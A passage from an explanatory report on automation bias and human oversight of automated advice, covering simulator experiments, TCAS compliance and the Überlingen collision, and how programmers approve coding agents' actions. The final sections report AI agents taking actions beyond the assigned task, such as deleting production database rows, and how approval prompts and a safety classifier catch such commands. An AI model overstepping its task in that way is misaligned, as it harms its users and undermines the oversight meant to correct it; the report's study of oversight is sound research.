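Perhaps the students knew they were in poor shape and compensated. That may be easier on one unusual night, with few other demands, than on the fourth night shift of a long rotation, so the finding does not justify using tired operators. It does suggest that the error rate depends on where people direct their effort. During the day, the students who followed the wrong diagnosis opened an average of only 61.5 percent of the readings they needed, while those who caught it opened all of them. Skipped checks therefore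 seem to have caused a larger share of the errors here than in the 2012 experiments.

An aid can also fail by giving no advice. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (2015), Wickens, Clegg and colleagues compared wrong advice with missing advice, each as the first failure after a run of correct advice. They treat wrong advice as the trigger for automation bias, and poor performance when advice is missing as a sign of complacency.

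When AutoCAMS participants lost the aid in the last block of the first experiment, they diagnosed faults about as accurately as they had before using it. One wrong diagnosis from the aid misled 43 percent of them. Losing the aid is only loosely comparable to having a copilot miss a fault, because the participants could see that the aid had gone and the master alarm still signaled a fault. If operators rely on the copilot to raise the alarm, as with the leaking heat exchanger, they can't tell from its silence whether it has missed a fault or the plant is running normally.

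*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review, explains both complacency and automation bias through attention. Complacency appears when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. On this account, operators move their attention away from a machine that is nearly always right because they have other things to do and their checks almost never find anything, not merely because they are lazy. Automation bias involves similar processes, even though it looks like a fault in decision making.

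Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Training may still reduce that bias, however, since wrong decisions dropped from nine to two with the early failure in the 2012 experiment.

### Students and single failures

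Each participant in the Berlin experiments received only one or two wrong diagnoses, so the 43 percent is a share of people and a poor guide to how any one of them would do over a year. Everyone might catch slightly more than half of all wrong advice, or some people might catch nearly all of it and others hardly any. In the second case, a plant would be well protected on some shifts and almost unprotected on others. Testing the same people repeatedly wouldn't easily resolve this, because after the first failure they know what to look for.

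Operators in a working plant might do better or worse than the participants in these experiments. Experienced operators know their process far better than a student knows a simulated space capsule after one day, and they have more to lose. On the other hand, they may have watched a copilot be right for months. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that they had to compress effects that normally develop over months and years into a few hours. One of the 19 diagnoses in their experiment was wrong. If a copilot errs once in a thousand recommendations, an operator might not see a bad one for weeks.

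Checking was easier in the simulation in one respect, because the readings always contradicted the wrong diagnosis, and anyone who opened and understood them could catch the error. The operator with the drifted thermometer could not have caught the error by checking the readings.

Results from students can still support a more limited conclusion. These participants had been trained, had passed a test, had been explicitly warned and had free access to the evidence, yet about two in five followed the wrong advice. A plant that adopts the training and cross-checking CISA recommends has reason to expect some improvement, but not to assume that its operators will catch nearly all wrong advice.

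### The dispute over licensed operators

Researchers have had a long and rather bad-tempered argument about whether such findings carry over to real control rooms. The argument concerns a broader claim called the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. According to this claim, more automation improves performance and lightens the workload while the automation works, but makes performance worse when it fails.

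In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the claim that a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails. Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. For each experiment, they ranked the systems from least to most automated and compared this with the ranking of the results. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average correlation between degree of automation and routine performance was +0.51. The correlation was −0.29 for situation awareness (how well people understood what was going on) and −0.34 for performance after the automation had broken down completely, though this last figure comes from only nine of the experiments.

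The meta-analysis also found a critical boundary between systems that analyse information and systems that recommend or carry out actions. Among experiments that included both kinds of system, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. If this were right, it would be bad news for advisory systems, because a copilot that recommends setpoints belongs to the second group.

However, that −0.90 comes from only two experiments, the first of the 2012 experiments and the sleep-loss study, both of which used AutoCAMS. In both, manual control was poorer with the aid that carried out the actions itself, which an advisory-only rule would not allow. The 2012 action-list group, who received recommendations and followed them by hand, kept improving.

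Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the lumberjack effect among licensed crews working through realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. A computerised system carried out varying amounts of the procedure. Situation awareness went up with more automation, although the model predicts that it should go down. Jamieson and Skraaning found no effect on workload or on how well the crews handled failures.

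The results were somewhat mixed. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), an earlier talk by Jamieson and Skraaning on the same experiment, reports a p-value of 0.05 for the effect on situation awareness, right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. The operators' own ratings of how far they had been out of the loop were consistent with the lumberjack model. A companion experiment in a French simulator, mostly with engineers who worked alone, found that automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on awareness, workload or the handling of failures.

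The talk also covered six studies with professional or military participants, including those two. Five measured situation awareness, and none of those five showed a loss. The studies are few and their tasks quite different, but they are reason enough not to assume that a pattern found among students will appear in a control room. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning question why design guidance still relies so heavily on a model whose predictions they doubt.

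Wickens and colleagues made five objections to the nuclear study:

- The procedure system never failed. What failed was a valve in the plant, and a system that helps crews manage faults may well go on helping when a valve sticks.
- The measure of situation awareness asked operators which readings mattered at a given moment. It did not ask whether they knew what those readings were.
- Jamieson and Skraaning gave too little weight to the operators' own ratings, which supported the model.
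- With eight crews in each condition, the study may have been too small to detect a real effect.
- It did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures.

Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. Wickens and colleagues accept that the 2014 meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and they call transfer an open question.

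The first objection matters most for advisory systems. The study can't be used to estimate a_w for licensed operators because the procedure system never gave the crews a wrong instruction. It is decent evidence that professionals can stay well informed while a machine does more of the work, but not that they would have stopped the machine when it was wrong. The meta-analysis doesn't provide that evidence either, because its figures for performance after a failure come from automation that stopped working completely, which is much easier to notice than automation that keeps running and gives bad advice.

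### AI support in a simulated chemical plant

Experiments with AI decision support in process control are still scarce. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the larger ones, run by a group from Politecnico di Torino and partners in Ireland, Denmark and Austria. Ninety-two people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, operated a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. The researchers divided them equally into four groups, each with one more kind of support than the one before. The first, the baseline group, had unranked alarms and procedures on paper. The second had alarms ranked by priority, the third also had the procedures on screen, and the fourth had an AI system as well.

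The AI combined a Bayesian network, which estimates the probable causes of a fault, with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error which actions work. It detected faults early, told the operator their likely consequences, and proposed a shortened procedure for the situation. Participants trained for an hour and then had an hour for three scenarios. In the easiest, a pressure controller on the methanol tank failed. In the second, the main nitrogen supply to the tank failed and the operator had to switch to a slow backup. In the hardest, a temperature controller failed amid a flood of alarms, and the operator had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes.

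*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu et al., 2025) reports results for 87 of the participants. In the two easier scenarios, people with AI support reacted and brought the plant back to normal sooner, and set off fewer alarms, than people who had the same procedures on screen without AI. In the nitrogen scenario, they also set the pump more accurately and ended with less serious consequences. In the hardest scenario, the only significant difference was that people with AI support acknowledged more alarms.

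The share of people who failed did not differ significantly between these two groups in any of the three scenarios, though with 21 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate reduction in failures. The AI mostly made people faster, and this benefit largely vanished when the situation became complicated, which is when an operator would most want help. Ranking the alarms, a far simpler measure, significantly reduced failures in the hardest scenario.

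The experiment included no deliberately wrong suggestions, so it provides no value for a_w, but it does show how advice can go unused. In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (2024), Amazu and colleagues report that many participants in the AI group preferred the ordinary on-screen procedures. Several did not immediately notice the AI's suggestions, and some turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time to work through the full procedure.

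Other participants tried to follow both the AI and the procedure, which overlapped. When the two seemed to disagree, participants became confused and stopped using the AI. Operators with years of experience and a procedure they trust might do this even more readily. If a plant adds a copilot without reconciling it with existing procedures, operators may therefore reject sound advice for a reason that has little to do with the model's quality.

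The researchers gave participants a button to acknowledge the AI's suggestions so that they could track acceptance. Participants often forgot to press it, so counting clicks could have missed advice that people followed.

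## Automated advice in cockpits and air traffic control

Most participants in the process-control experiments were students, but aviation researchers have run similar experiments with airline pilots. The term "automation bias" comes from their work. Aviation also has a year of radar data on how crews responded to automated advice during real flights, which is a rarer kind of evidence.

### A fire warning with no fire

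In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of glass-cockpit airliners, which have computer screens in place of most dials. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes the study's best-known test. The pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a simulator with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The researchers had reminded them that five other indicators could help confirm an engine fire. The alerting system then signaled a fire that none of those indicators confirmed.

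Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

The pilots could have defended accepting nearly every fire warning on the grounds that a pilot who ignores a real fire may lose the aircraft, while one who needlessly shuts down one of four engines can normally still land safely. Instead, *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) reports that they justified the shutdown by recalling several indicators that had confirmed the fire, although those indicators had not been there. Mosier calls this phantom memory. It resembles the AutoCAMS participants' reports of a normal nitrogen flow. An investigator who asks plant operators what they checked before accepting bad advice may therefore get a sincere but false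 answer.

Mosier and colleagues also tried making some pilots accountable for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may be more likely to report feeling accountable, so this doesn't show that feeling accountable makes pilots more careful.

### With the aid and without it

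The fire trial doesn't show what the pilots would have done without an alerting system. In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick directly compared performance with and without such a system, though their participants were students. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, gives the details.

Eighty students did a simplified flying task. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 such events over eight trials of about eight minutes each. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. It was right on 88 events, silent on six and wrong on six. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail but the gauges and map could not.

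Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it did not flag, while students without it missed 3 percent of those events. When the aid recommended something that the gauges or map contradicted, students followed it 65 percent of the time. Even so, students with the aid gave more correct responses overall, about 89 out of 100 compared with 84, because it helped so much on the events it got right.

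The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that its announcements were correct about 82 percent of the time, when the actual figure was 94 percent. They followed it anyway, so lowering plant operators' opinion of a copilot may not make them check its advice more. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map made more errors.

The AutoCAMS results left open whether people are all about equally likely to follow wrong advice. This experiment helps answer that question because each student received six wrong prompts. Of the 39 students with usable results, nine followed all six and one followed none. If every student had had the same 65 percent chance of following each prompt, only about three would have followed all six. The students therefore seem to have differed a good deal in how likely they were to follow wrong advice.

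Skitka then tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Overall they followed 54 percent of the wrong prompts. The pairs did no better than people working alone, although if two people each followed 54 percent and their mistakes were independent, both would follow the same wrong prompt only about 29 percent of the time. The second person in each pair also solved multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

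Adding the word "Verify" to every prompt had no effect. Students told they must verify each prompt followed 55 percent of the wrong ones, compared with 64 percent under ordinary training, a difference that was not statistically significant. Explaining automation bias and the two errors it causes lowered the figure to 43 percent, but had no effect on how often students missed events that the aid had not announced.

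That one success was not repeated in a similar test with professional aircrews. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (2001), in *Aircrews and automation bias*, found that neither training about the bias nor prompts to verify helped. Crews were as prone to automation bias as pilots flying alone, and the phantom memories of the engine fire appeared again. A plant that asks a second operator to countersign each recommendation shouldn't assume that this will catch many more errors.

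### Naming the condition or recommending the action

An aid can describe the situation only, or it can also recommend a response. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared the two for in-flight icing in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*. Ice on the tail can require nearly the opposite response to ice on the wings, so a pilot who acts on a wrong diagnosis can make the problem worse.

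Sarter and Schroeder had 27 pilots each fly 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that named the icing condition, and nine had a command display that recommended an action. Both displays helped when their information was accurate, but when it was inaccurate, pilots with either display did worse than pilots with no aid, particularly with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder conclude that a status display may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

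The AutoCAMS experiment found no such difference between an aid that only named the fault and one that also listed the steps, possibly because each fault had one matching repair, so accepting the diagnosis effectively meant accepting the action. With only nine people per group, the experiment could also have missed a difference. Still, a plant copilot that proposes a setpoint is a command display, and the icing results are a reason to consider having it report the condition instead, for example that yield is too low for this feed rate. The operator would then have to work out a remedy, which takes longer and would sometimes go worse than following a good recommendation.

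### The collision advisory that pilots must obey

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) advises pilots too, but aviation authorities want them to follow it every time. Each unit queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates from the replies how soon any of them could come dangerously close. TCAS first issues a traffic advisory, which only warns the crew to get ready. If the danger persists, it issues a resolution advisory, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, with an instruction such as "climb", "descend" or "level off". When both aircraft need an advisory, their units exchange messages so that one crew goes up and the other goes down.

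Under the standard procedure in Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts*, the pilot disconnects the autopilot and pitches the nose up or down until the vertical speed is in a green band on the display. The international standard gives the pilot five seconds to react. An aircraft in level flight then needs about three seconds to reach the usual descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute.

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter were flying at 36,000 feet on converging paths near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The air traffic controller noticed the conflict late and instructed the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the onboard collision avoidance system (TCAS) issued an advisory to climb in the Tupolev and to descend in the Boeing. The Tupolev crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction, and the Boeing crew followed TCAS. Both aircraft descended and collided,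 killing all 71 people on board.

The collision happened because the Boeing crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev crew followed the controller, who didn't know about either advisory. The aircraft would have moved apart if both crews had followed TCAS. Even if both had ignored it, the Boeing would have stayed level and the Tupolev would probably have passed beneath it. The Tupolev crew could not have resolved the conflict by examining the advisory more carefully, because they needed to know what the Boeing crew was about to do.

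The German investigators found that the rules on TCAS had been incomplete and partly contradictory. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) amended its procedures so that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's path until the conflict is over. The remaining exception, according to OPSGROUP, a membership organisation for people in flight operations, is that a crew may disregard the advisory if something more dangerous threatens the aircraft, such as terrain or a stall.

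Some aircraft can now carry out the advisory automatically. On Airbus aircraft with this function, the traffic advisory arms a special autopilot mode and the resolution advisory engages it. The pilot can leave the autopilot on and watch the vertical speed enter the green band, or take over at any time. The equivalent in a plant is a system that acts unless the operator vetoes the action. In an Airbus analysis of more than 130,000 A350 and A380 flights, crews left the autopilot on in 91 percent of resolution advisories. Airbus takes this as a sign that crews are confident in the function.

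### How often crews comply

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), a study for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, examines a year of radar data covering more than nine million flight hours in the busiest part of European airspace. It counts 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds and assesses pilot compliance with nearly all of them in two ways. The strict method compares the aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds with the required speed. The other allows for the pilot's reaction time and for how quickly an aircraft can change its vertical speed.

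| Advisory | Number | Followed, strict method | Followed, allowing for reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 148 | 22% | 30% |
| Descend | 122 | 25% | 34% |
| Level off, usually from a descent | 353 | 42% | 65% |
| Level off, usually from a climb | 406 | 44% | 61% |
| All four | 1,029 | 38% | 55% |

Compliance is far below 100 percent by either method. Airbus quotes 58.7 percent from the same research, close to the 59 percent that Michalski and Drozdowski give for airline crews alone. Compliance among business-jet crews was 40 percent.

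The strict method also classed 34 percent of responses as opposite to the advisory, and OPSGROUP told its readers that a third of aircraft had manoeuvred in the wrong direction. The share falls to 1 percent when reaction time is taken into account. Most of the "opposite" cases were aircraft that were climbing or descending fast when they received the advisory to level off, and were still doing so eight seconds later. Their crews responded late, and many levelled off soon afterwards.

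Lateness doesn't explain everything. Of 38 aircraft flying level when they received an advisory to climb or descend, two were following it eight seconds later and 24 had not responded, even by the more generous method. Radar timing is accurate only to within about four seconds, so some of these crews may have been about to respond. But even a delay can leave aircraft closer together. Among close encounters with a descend advisory, the aircraft passed an average of 393 feet apart vertically when the crew followed it and 250 feet when the crew didn't respond, although these averages come from only five and nine cases.

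The radar data can't show why crews didn't comply. Michalski and Drozdowski found poor compliance at high altitude too, so the common explanation that pilots at low altitude see the other aircraft and decide for themselves doesn't account for all of it. Many advisories may also look unnecessary to crews. About 65 percent were to level off, and these typically occur when an aircraft is rapidly approaching its assigned altitude with another aircraft just beyond it. The crew already plans to level off, but TCAS doesn't take that plan into account. Airbus has responded by making the autopilot approach the assigned altitude more gently after a traffic advisory, so that fewer level-off advisories occur.

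Compliance rates also depend on how compliance is measured. In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013), pilots complied for an average of 96.6 percent of an advisory's duration, but complied fully in only 68 percent of trial runs. A training programme improved compliance, while changes to the traffic display had no significant effect. Automatic execution increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced the time in compliance during crossing climbs, in which the aircraft has to climb through the other aircraft's altitude.

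### When near-total acceptance is the goal

EUROCONTROL considers a 55 percent acceptance rate for TCAS advisories a safety problem, and it lists failure to follow them among its five main operational risks. Its *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2022) warns that poor responses would seriously degrade the benefit of TCAS. The worry about plant operators who accept 97 percent of an AI copilot's proposals is the opposite, that they accept too many.

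One reason for the difference is coordination. When two aircraft have matching advisories, a pilot who doesn't follow theirs can cause a collision even if the other crew responds correctly, as happened at Überlingen. But coordination can't be the whole explanation, because in 84 percent of the encounters in the radar study only one aircraft received an advisory.

In every encounter, a crew has about five seconds to start responding, and looking out of the window is a poor way to judge whether a distant aircraft will pass 300 feet above or below. Rejecting a necessary advisory may kill everyone on board, which is far worse than the small detour in altitude that usually results from following an unnecessary one. Under the acceptance model, crews would therefore have to be extremely accurate at screening advisories for the screening to be worthwhile.

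The crew's job is to carry out the manoeuvre, not to act as a general check on whether TCAS is right. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can intervene effectively only if they understand when action is needed and have the control to take it. A crew with a resolution advisory has the control but rarely enough time to judge the advice. The exception in the ICAO rule is more manageable because pilots must watch for a stall or rising ground, and they have separate warnings for both.

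High acceptance is a fault only if the safety case relies on the operator to stop wrong advice. If a plant relies entirely on hard limits and a shutdown system for protection, an operator who enters every recommended setpoint does not weaken its safety case. The same behaviour at a plant that claims operator review cuts the risk tenfold makes that claim false. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. A plant creates this illusion if, after an accident, it blames the operator for approving advice that they had no way to check.

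### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

It is also a mistake to treat every override as a sign of vigilance. Air traffic controllers spot aircraft on conflicting paths and separate them, usually by changing a heading or an altitude. In *Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks Like They Think?*, Hilburn, Westin and Borst (2014) recorded how controllers solved simulated conflicts. When they later replayed those solutions to the same controllers as if an automated system had proposed them, the controllers rejected some of their own solutions.

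The controllers could not have been rejecting an unfamiliar way of thinking. They may have distrusted the advice because they believed it came from a machine. They may also have been inconsistent, since a conflict often has several safe solutions, and a controller who sends one aircraft left today may prefer to send the other one down tomorrow. A few rejections may have been improvements, because a person's first solution isn't always their best. None of these explanations requires the controller to have found a machine error.

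Plant operators face similar choices. To cool a reactor, one may prefer to cut the feed and another to increase the coolant flow, and either may reject a copilot's sound proposal because it isn't what they would have done. Suppose a copilot makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and an operator rejects 10 percent of the good ones out of preference. Even if the operator also catches every wrong one, 990 of the 1,090 overrides will be of good advice. Another operator with the same preferences who catches none of the wrong ones will still override 990 recommendations, so the two are hard to tell apart by override rate, much as Operators X and Y were by acceptance rate.

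The replay method could be useful in a plant's training simulator. If operators reject a fifth of their own past decisions when these are presented as the copilot's, the plant can expect them to reject roughly a fifth of the copilot's recommendations even when they haven't found an error.

### Time, certification and training

A plant that wants cockpit-style compliance has to consider how much time its operators have. A resolution advisory is useful for less than a minute. A proposal to raise a reactor's temperature for better yield can usually wait while someone takes a sample or reads a second thermometer, so there is little reason to train operators to accept it quickly. For urgent advice, such as a feed cut to stop a runaway reaction, prompt acceptance may well be the right rule, provided the plant has tested the advice beforehand and does not count the operator's review as a safeguard.

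Testing gives TCAS its biggest advantage over a plant copilot. European rules require aircraft to carry the same version of its collision-avoidance logic. Regulators approve that logic before it goes into service, and it doesn't change with the airline or the route. This is a large part of why it is reasonable to order pilots to obey it. A plant copilot may instead use a model trained on one site's history, and it may make different mistakes after retraining or a change of feedstock. If no outside body has certified the copilot's advice, the plant has to find out for itself how often that advice is wrong before asking operators to follow it without checking.

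Pilots also rehearse their response, though less often than one might expect. According to Airbus, current training programmes recommend practising the TCAS procedure at least once every three years. The *TCAS RA Survey* of pilots found that training covers the more demanding crossing manoeuvres only around 30 percent of the time. About 5 percent of pilots who had been in an event where the crew did not follow an advisory reported no TCAS training in the previous five years.

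Pilots practise a short, fixed manoeuvre that an instructor can grade by watching the vertical speed. Plant operators who serve as a check on the AI need to practise noticing that a plausible number is wrong, which is harder to rehearse and to grade. An instructor would need a stock of convincing wrong recommendations, each with some evidence of the error that the operator could find.

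## Approving AI actions at high volume in software work

The European radar study counted about one resolution advisory for every 7,700 flight hours, so a pilot seldom has to decide whether to follow one. A programmer who works with an AI coding agent may have to approve or refuse dozens or hundreds of actions a day. The company behind one of these agents has tested how often people stop a dangerous action. Its results are the closest thing available to a measurement of one-click approval at high volume, although a programmer's work differs from a plant operator's in several ways.

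### How a coding agent asks for permission

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that read and edit files and run commands. A programmer gives it a task, such as fixing a bug, and the agent searches the code, changes a few lines, runs the program and tries again. Until August 2026, Claude Code paused by default before running a command or changing a file. Its approval prompt shows the proposed action, and the programmer can approve it, refuse it, or approve it and tell the tool not to ask about similar actions again. An approved command runs immediately, as with one-click execution in a control room.

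*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approval prompts show commands but not their effects on files. The person approving has to work out those effects. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. In a collection of 290 incident reports, user review was a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without prompting, and in 31 the prompt had told the user too little, with some reports counted under both.

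Many Claude Code users have turned off some or all permission prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt. Five percent allowed every shell command. Another 43 percent allowed a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks off.

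These users had a human check and removed it themselves. If a plant puts an "always accept moves like this" option next to a copilot's approve button, operators can do the same, turning one-click approval into closed-loop control, possibly without any engineer reviewing the change.

### One dangerous command among the safe ones

Anthropic published its experiment in August 2026, when it announced that an automated check would replace permission prompts as the default for most subscribers. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text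 changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6 percent. Operator Y's a_w of 0.864 comes from this rate. With this many testers, the sampling error is only about two percentage points either way.

The automated check is a classifier, a model that evaluates each proposed action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also gives the number of commands on which the two disagreed, and the remaining figures in this table are calculated by subtraction.

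| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused about 15 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5 percent of those it allowed. If the two checks had been independent, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that got past the classifier, but they refused only 6. The testers and the classifier therefore tended to miss the same commands. Having these testers review the commands the classifier allowed would have raised the overall catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

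Testers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue probably explains the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who clicked fastest may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands that came early.

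### How far to trust the figure

Anthropic was justifying a product change and had built the classifier that performed best in the comparison. The testers were not working on their own code, so a careless approval could not harm them. Both are reasons to suspect that the 13.6 percent catch rate is too low for programmers at their usual work. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were plainly dangerous, which should have made them easier to catch than a subtle mistake. If programmers caught three times as many on their own projects, they would still approve about 59 percent of the dangerous commands.

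The company's data from real use provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The company had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to share data. Of these sessions, 6.3 percent of those approved manually contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4 percent of those under the classifier.

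Flagged sessions are not a random sample, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The flagging could also distort the ratio. If an attempted deletion triggers a flag even when the classifier blocks it, flagged sessions under the classifier will include many near misses, which alone would lower the share with actual harm.

Anthropic also reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many click without reading. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had reported 93 percent in March 2026. As with Operators X and Y, the approval rate by itself shows very little, and the evidence of poor checking comes from the experiment.

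Reviewers did much better in a smaller independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant that handled email, travel and purchases. One group of 34 people approved or denied each of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. They approved 40 percent of the actions that went beyond the task and 94 percent of those it required.

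That a_w of 0.40 is close to the AutoCAMS results and less than half of Anthropic's figure. More than a third of the actions were bad, so anyone paying attention soon learned to expect bad ones. The descriptions were in plain language, and the decisions took under two and a half minutes in total. Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which people may have welcomed.

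Yan also had a group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, yet this group approved 67 percent of the overreaching actions that came up for a decision. The comparison is rough because each person's rules determined which actions they saw, but it provides no evidence that people judge requests more carefully just because they get fewer of them.

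### What programmers say about their own checking

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners about permission requests. About 48 percent said they read the requests carefully, 34 percent said they skim them, and 21 percent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

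More than three quarters also said that they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. They may well do so, but 86 percent of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command. People who believe they slow down for risky requests can still fail to notice one.

Working on dangerous systems does not seem to make people more careful with approval prompts. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, 65 of whom worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of seven types of action, these 65 reported approving without close review more often than other developers did. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of the rest. Heavy users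 may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions this way, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

Developers who said they reviewed code carefully were not reliably more careful when approving an agent's actions. Among those who said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others, which is not a significant difference. However, developers who inspected diffs, which give the reader a concrete line-by-line comparison of what a change adds and removes, reported closer checking of four risky types of action. These are all self-reports from a volunteer sample, so they show which habits go together but not what causes them.

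### Plans and single commands

Claude Code sometimes presents a plan for approval before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of these plans, compared with 3 percent of permission prompts. The choice on the screen is similar in both cases, but approving a plan is a larger decision.

One likely reason is that a plan concerns something the user knows about. A programmer has a view on whether to rewrite a module or patch it, and can compare the plan with that view. A single command is only part of a plan, so to judge it the programmer has to work out what the agent is trying to do. A plan also comes once per task, at a natural pause, while commands interrupt other work.

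Developers' stated reasons for intervening fit this explanation. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 percent said they intervene because the agent has misunderstood the task or headed the wrong way, 54 percent because it has chosen a bad approach, and only 34 percent because it is about to run a risky or destructive command. Risky commands may be rarer, but developers seem to supervise the direction of the work more than its individual steps.

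The 39 percent doesn't measure how often users catch bad plans, though. Users may reject a sound plan because they prefer another, as the air traffic controllers did with their own solutions, and rejecting a plan causes little delay when the agent can revise it in seconds. Nobody has swapped in dangerous plans to see how many people would stop them. The contrast is decent evidence that people engage with plans, but weaker evidence that they would find the errors.

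A copilot that makes forty setpoint suggestions a shift could instead propose one plan every few hours, for example to raise throughput by 3 percent while keeping the reactor below 186 °C. An operator is more likely to have an opinion about a plan than about one of many small adjustments. But approving a plan doesn't check its individual steps, and a sensible plan can include a dangerous one, so the plant would need hard limits on each setpoint change.

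### Rejecting the work after it is done

Programmers also check what an agent has produced, which is a different task from approving its actions. They can run the program, read the code and take as long as they like.

For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to log their work with coding agents. In the Claude Code sessions, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46 percent of prompts. They interrupted it in another 4.5 percent of turns. Across all the agents, users committed (saved to the project's history) only 59 percent of the code the agents wrote.

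Users of one AI coding tool approve 97 percent of its permission prompts but object to its work about half the time. The two figures come from different samples, and people who volunteer their logs may be unusually engaged. But the figures are compatible if programmers let the agent act and then judge the result, which is reasonable when a bad result is visible and easy to discard.

User objections work less well for catching faults that aren't visible. Baumann and colleagues ran an automated security scanner on the committed changes. The scanner flagged 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in sessions where the agent had written more than 99 percent of the code, compared with 0.12 where humans had written all of it and 0.15 where both had contributed. Users pushed back about as often in all three kinds of session. Scanner warnings are not confirmed flaws, and agents may write different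 kinds of programs than people write alone. Even so, frequent objections to an agent's work don't guarantee that users are finding its hidden errors.

### When reviewers can't keep up

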